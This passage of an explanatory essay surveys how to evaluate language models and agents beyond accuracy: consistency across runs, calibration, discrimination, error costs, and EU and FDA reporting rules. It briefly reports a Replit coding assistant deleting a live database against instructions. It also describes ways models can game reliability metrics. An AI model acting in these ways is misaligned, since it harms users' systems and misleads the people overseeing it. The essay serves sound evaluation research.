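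The type of task probably explains part of the contrast with the agent tests. The physics and Scrum tests each required a single response, while an agent may take dozens of steps. If each step had a 2% chance of sending a run in a decisively different direction, a 50-step run would have a 64% chance of diverging. Real agents can sometimes recover from a bad step, so the effect may be smaller.

Mehta tested the same four models on two kinds of task, and the results support this explanation. On short search tasks, which averaged four or five steps, the standard deviation of the number of steps ranged from 8% of the mean for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 22% for Llama 3.1 70B. On programming tasks, which averaged between 10 and 82 steps, it ranged from 18% for Claude to 69% for Llama, even though the temperature was lower. The models ranked in the same order on both tests, so consistency also depends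 on the model. However, these figures only measure variation in the number of steps, and two runs of different lengths can still reach the same result.

Accuracy also contributes to the contrast. If two runs are each 97% accurate, they can disagree on at most 6% of questions that have one right answer, so the best model in the Scrum study could not vary much between runs. The studies used different models and settings, so they cannot show how much of the difference comes from the task alone.

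### How a steady average can hide changing answers

A model's overall accuracy can stay the same while its individual answers change, because new errors on some questions offset improvements on others. Across the five runs of the physics test, for example, the number of tasks a model passed had an average standard deviation of only 0.94. Yet on average, almost five of the 28 tasks changed between pass and fail at least once.

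Vilar and colleagues don't report how often individual answers changed, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a model gets question $i$ right. If the model's results on the $N$ questions vary independently from run to run, the variance of its overall accuracy is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i).$$

Two runs differ on question $i$ if one is right and the other wrong, which has probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$. The average share of questions on which they differ is therefore

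$$\frac{2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i) = 2N\sigma^2.$$

GPT-5 mini had the largest standard deviation in the study, 0.583 percentage points, when prompted to justify its answers from the official Scrum guide. With 993 questions, the formula gives a difference of 6.7%, or about 67 questions that one run gets right and another gets wrong. Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest standard deviation, 0.1 points with the plainest prompt, which implies a difference of about two questions. Estimates from five runs are imprecise, but the gap between the models is large, even though both look stable if you consider only their overall accuracy.

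The same problem affects Rabanser and colleagues' robustness scores, which compare average accuracy before and after a change. If rewording made an agent fail ten tasks it had solved and solve ten it had failed, its robustness would be a perfect 1, even though the agent would now fail a customer who needed one of the first ten tasks done.

Small changes in average scores can change the ranking of models that are close. Mehta simulated 10,000 evaluations of four models, with each evaluation using one randomly chosen run per question. In 29.3% of them, the models ranked in a different order than they did over all ten runs. The closest two models were 1.5 percentage points apart, and the test had only 200 questions. In the Scrum study, which had larger gaps between models and 993 questions, the ranking never changed.

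### When a model repeats its mistakes

A model can be very consistent because it has learned the right answers or because it keeps making the same errors. Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, tested five models small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Each model answered 200 questions from each of three medical tests at temperature zero, with every question worded five ways. The consistency score is the share of a question's five answers that match the most common one. It therefore measures the effect of rewording, whereas the studies above repeated identical requests.

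Of the four models trained to follow instructions, Gemma 2 was the most consistent on all three tests, scoring 0.845 to 0.888. It was also the least accurate, at 33.0% to 43.5%. Llama 3.2 was the most accurate, at 49.0% to 65.0%, but its consistency was only 0.774 to 0.807. The fifth model, Meditron, was trained on medical texts but not to follow instructions, and it often failed to give a usable answer.

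On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, Gemma 2 gave the same answer to all five wordings of 127 questions, but only 50 of those answers (39%) were right. On the other 73 questions, its most common answer was right about 41% of the time, so agreement was not a useful sign of correctness. Hariprasad suggests that the model may have picked up habits such as preferring options in certain positions. Always choosing option B, for example, would give the same answer to every wording, whether or not it was correct.

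These results cover a few small models, and the differences in consistency on one of the three tests could be due to chance. The results don't show that more consistent models are generally less accurate. Hariprasad also advises against prompts that ask a model to act as a doctor. This wording lowered Phi-3 Mini's accuracy on MedQA to 26.5%, from 48.0% with the most direct wording. But it gave Llama 3.2 its best result on PubMedQA, so the effect depends on the model and the test.

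When the answer is a score, repeated runs can also agree closely without being very accurate. In *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?*, Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues (2026) had three models estimate anxiety and depression from transcripts of 111 people talking about their daily lives, and compared the estimates with each person's answers to a standard questionnaire. They ran each model three times on every transcript and measured repeatability by the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if the runs agree perfectly on how people differ and close to 0 if the differences are mostly noise.

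Gemma-2-9B's estimates were extremely repeatable, with intraclass correlations of 0.947 to 0.964, but they correlated only moderately with the questionnaire scores, between 0.38 and 0.48. A clinic that reran the model to check a doubtful score would nearly always get a similar number, but the match would be little evidence that the score was right.

Llama-3.1-8B's repeatability depended on the quality of the transcript. With human transcripts, it was 0.753 for anxiety and 0.818 for depression. With transcripts from a small speech-recognition model with a 10.1% error rate, it fell to 0.358 and 0.381. On those same transcripts, Llama's depression estimates, averaged over three runs, still had a correlation of 0.42 with the questionnaire, slightly higher than Gemma's 0.38. Averaging had removed some of Llama's random variation, but it cannot remove an error that a model makes on every run. The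 difference between the two correlations is too small to show that Llama was better, but Llama's much lower repeatability clearly didn't make its averaged estimates much worse.

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) studied whether a model agrees with its own work, which is a different kind of consistency. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" is correct, then has to solve the new question. They ran 12 such tests on ten models, covering 491 concepts. They then measured how often the models repeated a set of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed.

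Models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of these mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy on medical exam questions. They estimate that a 0.2 rise in the consistency score, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, goes with about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake. They call this the consistency dilemma because developers want models that can check their own work, but a model that has the same blind spots when it checks may approve its own errors.

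The evidence for the dilemma is limited. The pattern appears only across models, so it rests largely on ten data points. Within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes on that concept. The link also became much weaker without one of the 12 tests, which asks whether a model will accept a right answer with incomplete reasoning. A tendency to approve everything could raise some consistency scores, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from consistency. Higher exam accuracy still went with fewer repeated mistakes in their data.

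Different models can also make the same error consistently. All three models in the Scrum study agreed that the "Product Owner" is mainly responsible for engaging stakeholders. This is a common view in the industry, but according to the answer key, the whole team is responsible. The models gave the same answer under all three prompts, so neither repeating the question nor asking another of the models would have revealed a problem.

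Faulty grading can also make a model appear to make consistent errors. Vilar and colleagues describe another question that all the models got wrong, but they consider it ambiguous because the official guide supports both the models' answer and the one in the key. If a test marks a right answer as wrong, a reliable model will give that answer every time and appear to repeat a mistake. Counts of consistent errors are therefore especially sensitive to mistakes in the answer key.

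### Does inconsistency warn of error?

In the main experiment, Mehta tested whether disagreement between runs can identify errors. Four models each answered 200 HotpotQA questions ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for 8,000 runs in total. Mehta called a question consistent if the model used at most two different sequences of actions and inconsistent if it used at least four. A model made an error on a question if its most common answer was wrong, and the last column shows how many of these errors were on consistent questions.

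| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy, consistent questions | Accuracy, inconsistent questions | Share of errors on consistent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 86.4% | 60.3% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 85.9% | 53.1% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 82.3% | 64.7% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 86.5% | 41.2% | 32% |

Every model was much more accurate on consistent questions than on inconsistent ones. Hard questions explain part of this gap, because they cause both more errors and more varied behaviour. Mehta therefore divided the questions into three groups by the average accuracy of all four models and measured the gap within each group. The figures below are accuracy on consistent questions minus accuracy on inconsistent ones, in percentage points.

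| Group | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (132 questions) | −0.5 | +6.8 | +11.2 | +16.5 |
| Medium (32 questions) | +6.4 | +15.0 | +6.7 | +34.3 |
| Hard (36 questions) | −5.8 | +8.9 | −5.6 | −4.2 |
| Hard, more lenient grading | +9.7 | +16.1 | +8.9 | +11.5 |

On hard questions, the gap reversed for three of the four models, so their consistent answers were wrong more often than their inconsistent ones. Mehta attributes the reversal to grading. The original method marked an answer right only if it contained the reference answer or the reference answer contained it, so it rejected "Kelly Osbourne" when the reference was "Kelly Lee Osbourne". About 30% of the consistent answers it marked wrong on hard questions were right. When Mehta instead gave credit to answers that shared enough words with the reference, consistent answers did better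 for all four models.

Questions with grading problems are likely to end up in the hard group, because it contains the questions models scored worst on. But the other 70% or so of those answers were real mistakes that the models repeated. The comparisons within groups are also imprecise, since some rest on as few as six consistent questions. When Mehta controlled for difficulty across all 200 questions, the link between consistency and accuracy remained clear for Gemini, became weak for GPT-5 and Llama, and disappeared for Claude.

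Difficulty explains much of the link between consistency and accuracy, but this may not matter to someone deciding which answers to check, because a signal that only reveals difficulty is still useful. The same is true of confidence. Mehta tested a rule that runs the agent three times and accepts the answer only if all three runs agree. For Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, the rule accepted answers to 54% to 62% of the questions, and accuracy on those questions was 87% to 88%, a gain of 6 to 14 percentage points. Gemini gained only about one point.

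Taking the most common of the three answers helped much less, by at most two points. Voting can correct an occasional mistake, but not an early one that the agent repeats on most runs. Accepting only unanimous answers at least leaves some of these questions for a person to answer, though it triples the cost of running the agent.

Disagreement was also a better warning than the models' stated confidence. On 100 of the questions, with five runs each, disagreement had an AUROC of 0.65 for Claude, 0.73 for GPT-5 and 0.74 for Llama. The AUROC for stated confidence ranged from 0.48 to 0.55, close to chance. Combining the two brought no improvement.

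But disagreement predicted errors least well for Claude, the most accurate model. With the best measure of disagreement for each model, AUROC was 0.62 for Claude, 0.69 for GPT-5, 0.71 for Llama and 0.78 for Gemini. Claude behaved consistently on 61% of the questions it got wrong, so a user who checked only inconsistent cases would have missed most of its errors. Four models are too few to establish a general rule, and in the Qwen3 series described earlier, agreement between answers became a better signal as the models became larger and more accurate. Evaluators therefore need to test each system separately to learn whether inconsistency is a useful warning.

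## The argument for measuring more than accuracy

When errors have serious consequences, one system can be much more useful than another that is equally accurate. This is the main reason to measure calibration, discrimination and consistency as well as accuracy. The argument is strongest where someone can take over the doubtful cases and the right answers eventually become known. It is much weaker where errors have minor consequences. Ordinary tests are also too small to rule out very rare disasters.

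The argument has five premises:

1. An error costs more than a right answer gains.
2. People decide case by case whether to rely on a system.
3. Accuracy is an average, so it doesn't show how likely an error is in the case at hand.
4. Nobody can work out the other properties from accuracy.
5. Evaluators can measure them at a reasonable cost.

If all five are true, evaluators should measure these properties before a system goes into use, because otherwise its users will discover them through harmful errors.

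### When to act on an answer

Suppose a right answer gains $G$, a wrong one loses $L$, and referring the case to a person is worth 0. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, acting on it gains on average

$$pG - (1-p)L,$$

which is above zero only when

$$p > \frac{L}{L+G}.$$

This is the same rule for answering under an error penalty as in the previous discussion of scoring, except that the penalty now comes from the harm an error does in practice. With $G=1$ and $L=9$, the threshold is 0.9. Suppose three systems each get 900 of 1,000 cases right.

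- The constant system states 0.90 every time. Acting on all its answers gains 900 and loses 100 × 9 = 900, so the total is 0, the same as referring every case.
- The sorting system states 0.99 on 800 cases and 0.54 on the other 200, and it is right at exactly those rates. Acting on the 800 gives 792 right answers and 8 wrong ones, for a gain of 792 − 72 = 720. Acting on the other 200 would lose 720, so its users refer them.
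- The overconfident system states 0.99 every time. Users who believe it act on every case and expect to gain 990 − 90 = 900, but they gain 0.

The table shows the total gain for other costs, if users act whenever the stated confidence is above the threshold.

| Loss from an error | Threshold | Constant | Sorting | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 500 | 760 | 500 |
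| 9 | 0.90 | 0 | 720 | 0 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0 | 640 | −1,000 |

The constant system is perfectly calibrated, but at a loss of 9 its users gain nothing from this. At a loss of 19, calibration lets them avoid losing 1,000, because they know to refer every case. Good discrimination isn't enough either. If the sorting system stated 0.95 instead of 0.54 on the 200 hard cases, its AUROC would still be 0.90, but at a loss of 9 its users would act on every case and gain 0.

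Higher accuracy can make up for poor discrimination. A constant system that was right 97.2% of the time would also gain 720 if each wrong answer lost 9. A buyer therefore has no reason to prefer the system with the most informative confidence if another is accurate enough.

### How much errors cost

When a wrong answer does only as much harm as a right answer does good, all three systems are equally valuable, and a buyer needs to know only their accuracy. The premise about the harm errors do is true of only some uses. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, contrast a made-up meaning for an acronym with a more dangerous error, a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. Agents can do more damage because they act. Rabanser and colleagues cite a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite being told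 not to.

The value of a referral also varies. If it is worth $v$ instead of 0, acting pays when

$$p > \frac{L+v}{L+G}.$$

If a referral takes up doctor's time worth half a point and achieves nothing else, $v$ is −0.5 and the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.85. Users of the constant system should then act on every answer. If nobody is available and leaving a case undecided is as bad as an error, $v$ is −9 and the threshold is zero, so confidence cannot change the decision.

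Giving a referral a value of 0 is a demanding assumption. If the person who takes over has to answer, and their errors do as much harm as the system's, they must be right on 90% of the referred cases, which are often the hardest, for a referral to be worth 0 on average.

### How people use confidence

Software can automatically send every case below a confidence threshold to a person, but more often someone reads an answer and decides whether to believe it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people make this decision in experiments with 301 participants in the United States.

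Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, measured by token probabilities that participants couldn't see. In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations. The table compares how well the models' confidence and the participants' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones.

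| Model | Type of question | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, participants' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | Short answer | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The participants were only slightly better than chance, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The explanations did not convey the information in the token probabilities. UC Irvine (2025) noted in its account of the study that language models' answers did not automatically show users how confident the models were.

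In the second experiment, another 179 participants read explanations that began with wording such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure" and came in three lengths. Participants trusted answers more when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations didn't help them recognize errors.

The researchers then kept only the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. Participants' estimates for these responses were better calibrated and discriminated better between correct and incorrect answers. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, because they could recognize a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to replace it. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared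 with 39% for the model on the same questions.

The participants were not experts, and experts might have done better. But experts don't always solve the problem if they find the same cases hard as the AI does. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier study in which confidence scores made people accept more high-confidence recommendations and fewer low-confidence ones. Their decisions didn't improve, because they also struggled with the cases on which the AI had low confidence. In other work the paper reviews, hedged wording made people accept fewer answers overall but didn't improve their accuracy.

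Showing users the AI's uncertainty can also do harm. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that showing uncertainty for individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often without helping them find errors. Showing it for the relationships described in an answer made people less likely to click links or search the web. They seemed to treat this information as a substitute for checking.

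*Learning to Trust* (2026) examines whether users can learn to correct for a biased confidence score. To do so, they would have to compare many scores with what turned out to be true. A doctor who learns the correct diagnosis months later, or never, has little chance to do this.

People do adjust how much they rely on an AI from case to case, as the argument requires, but often for bad reasons, such as the length of an explanation. Accurate confidence scores improve decisions only if people see them in a usable form and have a better way to handle doubtful cases than relying on the AI.

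### What an average hides

If a user knows only that the system is right 90% of the time, the correct probability that it is right in a given case is 90%. The system's confidence improves on this estimate by placing the case in a smaller group, such as the 200 hard cases in the example. But the 54% for that group is still an average, and the group could include some easy cases and some hopeless ones.

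Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, show why the choice of group matters. For each of 160,000 people in US census data, they gave 17 language models ten facts, such as age and place of birth, and obtained a risk score, here the probability that the person earned over $50,000 a year.

The instruction-tuned versions of Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B gave Black people lower scores than Asian people who were equally likely to have a high income. The average difference was 0.17 for Mixtral and 0.13 for Yi. If an organization applied the same threshold to everyone, a Black person would need a higher actual chance of a high income than an Asian person to pass it. The other models didn't show such large differences, and some versions without instruction tuning erred in the opposite direction.

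Averages can hide failures in calibration as well as in accuracy. Overall accuracy can hide a group on which the system always fails, and an overall calibration score can hide errors that cancel between groups.

### Would a more capable system be reliable anyway?

The most direct objection to measuring reliability separately is that it will improve as systems become more capable. Rabanser and colleagues accept this only for a system with perfect accuracy. They compare reliability to fairness. A classifier that never errs cannot have a higher error rate for one group than for another, but real classifiers make errors, so their error rates can differ between groups.

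The accuracy a system needs depends on how much is lost when it makes an error. Suppose a system is 99% accurate, and each correct answer gains 1 while each error loses 9. Over 1,000 cases, acting on every answer gains 990 − 90 = 900. Using confidence to identify and avoid all ten errors would add only 90, so the objection is reasonable. If each error lost 999 instead, acting on every answer would lose 9,000 overall and avoiding the ten errors would be worth 9,990, so the objection would be dangerous.

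In some tasks, perfect accuracy is impossible because the available information doesn't determine the outcome. Two people with the same ten census facts can have different incomes, so no system can be right about both. The best method in the risk-score study was XGBoost, a standard statistical technique trained on data from 1.5 million other people. It was right 82% of the time and almost perfectly calibrated.

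The table shows some of the results. ECE here compares the risk score with the share of people who earned over $50,000. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen high earner has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who earned less.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, original | 70% | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 69% | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o mini, choosing between two options | 74% | 0.24 | 0.85 |
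| GPT-4o mini, stating a probability | 78% | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Logistic regression | 74% | 0.03 | 0.79 |
| XGBoost | 82% | 0.00 | 0.90 |

A model's accuracy is not enough to predict whether its confidence is justified. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and GPT-4o mini were equally accurate when choosing between two options, but GPT-4o mini's expected calibration error (ECE) was eight times as high. The two versions of Llama 3 70B were about equally accurate, but the original was underconfident by 0.07 on average and the tuned version was overconfident by 0.22.

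Tasks like this one also expose overconfidence that ordinary question-answering tests can hide. If every question has a definite answer and a model is nearly always right, it can be well calibrated by always being nearly certain. When outcomes are uncertain, even the best possible system must often give an intermediate probability. Cruz and colleagues found that the tuned models instead pushed their multiple-choice probabilities towards 0 or 1, however much information they had.

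*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to 316 tasks from 31 datasets, in subjects such as finance, medicine and transport. Median ECE was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B. On many tasks, a model's risk scores were consistently too high or consistently too low. But more extreme scores were usually more accurate, and this link was stronger on tasks the model did well. Capability and discrimination therefore tended to improve together, even though the probabilities were often wrong.

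AI systems have since become much better at predicting uncertain outcomes. By July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems forecast events about as accurately as superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. Even when a forecaster is well calibrated, three in ten of the events they call 70% likely won't happen. Capability in such tasks is largely the ability to give good probabilities, which a count of right and wrong answers measures poorly.

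### When consistency is worth having

Another objection is that some of these properties aren't always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a brainstorming tool should not produce the same ideas every time, whereas programmers usually want an automated build process to give identical results. An agent that always follows the same steps is easier to audit but may adapt less well to obstacles. The researchers suggest that users reweight or leave out measures that conflict with their purpose.

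Even in high-stakes work, consistency is valuable mainly for what it allows users to do. Suppose two agents each succeed on 90% of 1,000 tasks, and each success gains 1 while each failure loses 9. The first agent always fails on the same 100 tasks, so after testing it, users can refer those tasks elsewhere and gain 900 from the rest. The second has a 10% chance of failing on any task. Its users cannot learn from testing which runs will fail, so without a useful confidence score, they gain nothing on average over referring every task.

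The first agent's advantage disappears if new tasks keep arriving and nobody can tell which ones resemble the 100 failures.

Consistency can also matter because people expect equal treatment. If an airline agent approves one customer's refund and refuses another's in the same circumstances, the average cost of its errors doesn't account for the unequal treatment.

### What the measurements cost

Once evaluators have marked a system's answers to measure accuracy, they need only a confidence score for each answer to measure calibration and discrimination. Running the models is often cheap. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 forecasting questions for between $0.36 and $30.32 per model.

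Measuring consistency and robustness requires more runs but no additional answer key. The 15-model agent study used five unchanged runs and five rewordings. With the same number of runs, Nel's most expensive test would cost about $300, though long agent tasks can cost far more.

Finding out the right answers is usually the main expense. A hospital may need specialists to review each case or have to wait for patients' outcomes. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) recommends recalibrating a clinical risk model on at least 500 local patients if its developers had little data or the local population is different. It advises against recalibrating when the developers had a large sample from the same population.

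Rare errors require much larger samples. If a system's error rate is 1%, the chance that it gets 299 independent cases right in a row is

$$0.99^{299} \approx 0.0495.$$

To show at the usual 95% confidence level that an error rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs about 300 cases without an error. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and demonstrating that rate would take about three billion hours without one. No evaluator can test this directly before deployment. In nuclear power, they note, the US regulator models thousands of ways a reactor could fail.

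Measuring more than accuracy takes little extra work for common errors and for properties that show up in a few hundred cases. It takes more for the rarest and most severe errors, because a good score on a normal test is weak evidence that a system is safe from them.

### When the setting changes

Measurements made before deployment may not apply afterwards. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to give a probability for each. They excluded 13 problems that turned out to be already solved or badly stated.

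The model's average stated probability for the other 87 problems was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved nine, or 10.3%. Solving nine open problems is impressive, but the stated probabilities would have badly misled anyone who planned their work around them.

The probabilities still helped rank the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75%, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time would have done better to start with the problems the model rated highest. The result rests on only nine successes, several of them on related problems. The selection may also have exaggerated the overconfidence, because a model that picks the problems it rates highest will tend to pick those it has overrated.

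Medicine provides a less extreme example. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) tested a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. The researchers corrected its probabilities using MIMIC-IV, a database from a Boston hospital, and its ECE on that database fell to between 0.010 and 0.015. On eICU-CRD, a database from many other US hospitals, the corrected model's calibration slope was 0.72. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means the predictions are too extreme. If there is no other error, a slope of 0.72 means patients with a predicted risk of 1% have an actual risk of about 3.5%.

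The correction was still worthwhile because it nearly halved the model's Brier score at the other hospitals, from 0.174 to 0.088. Always predicting the average death rate would have scored 0.105, so the model beat that baseline only after the correction.

If only the probabilities are wrong, a new site can keep the model's ranking and correct the numbers with local cases. But it also has to check that the ranking holds there. Ren and colleagues found that the choice of dataset explained only 19% of the variation in how well GPT-4o mini ranked outcomes. Most of the variation was between different predictions from the same dataset, so predicting one fact about a group of people well was weak evidence that the model would predict another well. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* also advises against presenting high stated confidence as a probability unless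 someone has validated it for that task and setting.

Accuracy can also change between settings, so this objection is a reason to measure more. But it also means that calibration is not a permanent property of a model, so a developer cannot certify it once for all users.

### Optimizing for the score

Developers use test scores to choose data, designs and training methods, so any published measure can become a target. Kalai and colleagues show how this already happens with accuracy. They had four models answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and decline when the two answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers for all four, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but also reduced right answers, so a developer judged only by accuracy would reject the change.

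Other measures can also be gamed. A model can lower its ECE by stating a constant confidence, or be consistent by failing every task. Rabanser and colleagues warn that improving reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures could create a false sense of security, and that organizations could use good scores to justify deploying a system too early.

Reporting several measures together exposes the simplest ways to game a single measure. A model that always reports the same confidence gets an AUROC of 0.5, and an agent that always fails gets a pass^k of zero. Protecting against a developer who trains on the test questions still requires new or private cases.

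### Could one cost figure replace the list?

A hospital that can put a value on each outcome of its decisions may not need separate scores for calibration, discrimination and accuracy. It can run each system on past cases, apply its own decision threshold, add up the gains and losses, and choose the system with the highest total. The total reflects each property to the extent that it affects the hospital's decisions.

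In the intensive-care study, the model had a worse calibration slope at the new hospitals than gradient boosting, a standard method (0.72 against 0.84), but its average predicted risk was closer to the actual rate, so neither was clearly better calibrated. The researchers also calculated net benefit, which counts correct warnings and subtracts false alarms, weighted according to the risk threshold for giving a warning. By this measure, the model did slightly better than gradient boosting at thresholds above 15%. That result is more useful than the calibration results to a hospital that acts at those levels of risk.

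However, such a figure applies only to one set of costs. Suppose a fourth system is right 95% of the time and always states 0.95. If an error costs 1, it gains 900 over 1,000 cases, and the sorting system gains 800. If an error costs 9, it gains 500, and the sorting system gains 720. The sorting system gains more once an error costs more than about 3.8. A developer whose customers include both schools and hospitals cannot choose one figure for all of them.

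The Brier score is one way to average over different costs. If we scale the costs so that $G+L=1$, the threshold $t$ equals $L$. For a wrong answer with confidence $p$, a user acts and loses $t$ at every threshold below $p$. For a right answer, a user refers the case and misses a gain of $1-t$ at every threshold above $p$. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, these losses are

$$\int_0^p t\,dt = \frac{p^2}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad \int_p^1 (1-t)\,dt = \frac{(1-p)^2}{2},$$

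which is exactly half of what each answer adds to the Brier score. The score therefore gives a threshold of 0.1 as much weight as one of 0.9, even if a hospital would never act at 0.1.

Different measures can also lead people to choose different models. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) ranked language models on forecasting by Brier score, calibration and the return from betting on their forecasts in prediction markets, and the order depended on the measure.

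A single score also requires someone to decide how much weight each kind of harm gets. In their separate safety score, Rabanser and colleagues give violations a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so the worst counts only four times as much as the mildest. A hospital that used a single score would need a credible weight for a preventable death.

An expected-cost figure is therefore the best basis for choosing a system when the user, the costs and the kinds of cases are known. Developers who sell to many users still need the separate measures, as do users whose costs and cases may change. The figure also doesn't show whether a poor result comes from bad probabilities, which a hospital can often correct, or from a poor ranking, which it usually can't.

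### Where the argument applies

All five premises can hold for a diagnostic system that sends its doubtful cases to specialists. Errors can cause serious harm, staff decide about each patient, and the hospital can collect a few hundred cases with known outcomes. The argument is much weaker for brainstorming or rough drafts, where a bad suggestion wastes a few seconds and variety may be welcome.

Rabanser and colleagues argue more generally that systems should have to be more reliable the more autonomy they have. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant if a person approves its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone. This explains why coding assistants became popular while still making many mistakes. But a reviewer is a safeguard only if they have the time and knowledge to find errors. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study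 could overrule the model, and doing so lowered accuracy.

If an agent works unattended and cannot pass a task to anyone, confidence in individual answers can't improve its decisions. The operator has to decide in advance which tasks to give it, and so needs to know whether the tasks it fails on are recognizable and how much damage the worst failure could do. If the worst failure is catastrophic and too rare to appear in testing, none of these measurements can justify letting the agent act alone, and the operator has to limit what it can do.

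## What to report before deployment

Official rules require AI developers to report more about accuracy than about confidence or consistency. The European Union's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to declare their accuracy, but its article on accuracy doesn't mention calibration or repeated runs. Researchers in clinical prediction have more developed recommendations, which cover calibration and the consequences of errors. Developers of language models also need to test whether answers stay the same when a question is repeated or reworded.

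### Several measures for the same tasks

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to measure more than accuracy in language models. Its benchmark, HELM, covers 16 core tasks and seven properties: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The team measured 98 of the 112 combinations of task and property, and tested 30 models from 12 organizations under the same conditions. Before HELM, evaluators had tested the average model on only 17.9% of these tasks. The project cost about $38,000 in fees for commercial models and used 19,500 hours of processor time for open ones.

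The results showed that accuracy did not reliably predict calibration. More accurate models were better calibrated on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, but worse calibrated on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense. Accuracy and robustness were strongly correlated across models, with some large exceptions. One model with 530 billion parameters was the third most accurate on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, at 72.6%, but its score fell to 38.9% when the text had small changes such as typos.

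HELM's robustness score uses the worst result across several versions of each question, so newly solved questions can't offset newly failed ones the way they can in a score that compares averages.

HELM's seven properties do not include consistency between identical runs. According to Rabanser and colleagues, agent benchmarks also leave it out, typically reporting one accuracy figure from a single run in a fixed environment.

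### What regulators ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as some used in education, law enforcement and medical devices, to have "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle (European Commission, *Article 15*). Providers, the companies that develop a system and put it on the market, must state in the instructions for use its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

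Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that "accuracy" in the law means how well a system does the job it was designed for, not only its share of right answers. Providers must justify their choice of measures in their technical documentation and give results for relevant groups of people. A provider could therefore report calibration, but Article 15 doesn't specifically require it.

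The duty to perform consistently is also different from a duty to report repeated runs. A system that is right in 90% of cases in both January and June has performed consistently, even if a second run would change many of its individual answers. Under Article 15, systems should also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, but the article doesn't prescribe a test for this.

No provider has to comply with Article 15 yet. An amending law postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026 (full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, including education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as MRI scanners. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. The amendment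 also lets the Commission limit the accuracy rules for some products if existing safety law protects people equally well.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published nonbinding draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. It recommends that labels give performance results with confidence intervals, separately for groups defined by characteristics such as age, sex and disease severity, and for each decision threshold that users can choose.

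A confidence interval measures a different kind of uncertainty from the confidence scores in earlier sections. It shows how far a test result might be from the device's true performance, given the limited number of patients tested. A device could have a narrow interval around an accuracy of 90% and still give doctors no sign of which patients it gets wrong. The draft's example measures for the label include AUROC and counts of false alarms and missed cases, but not calibration.

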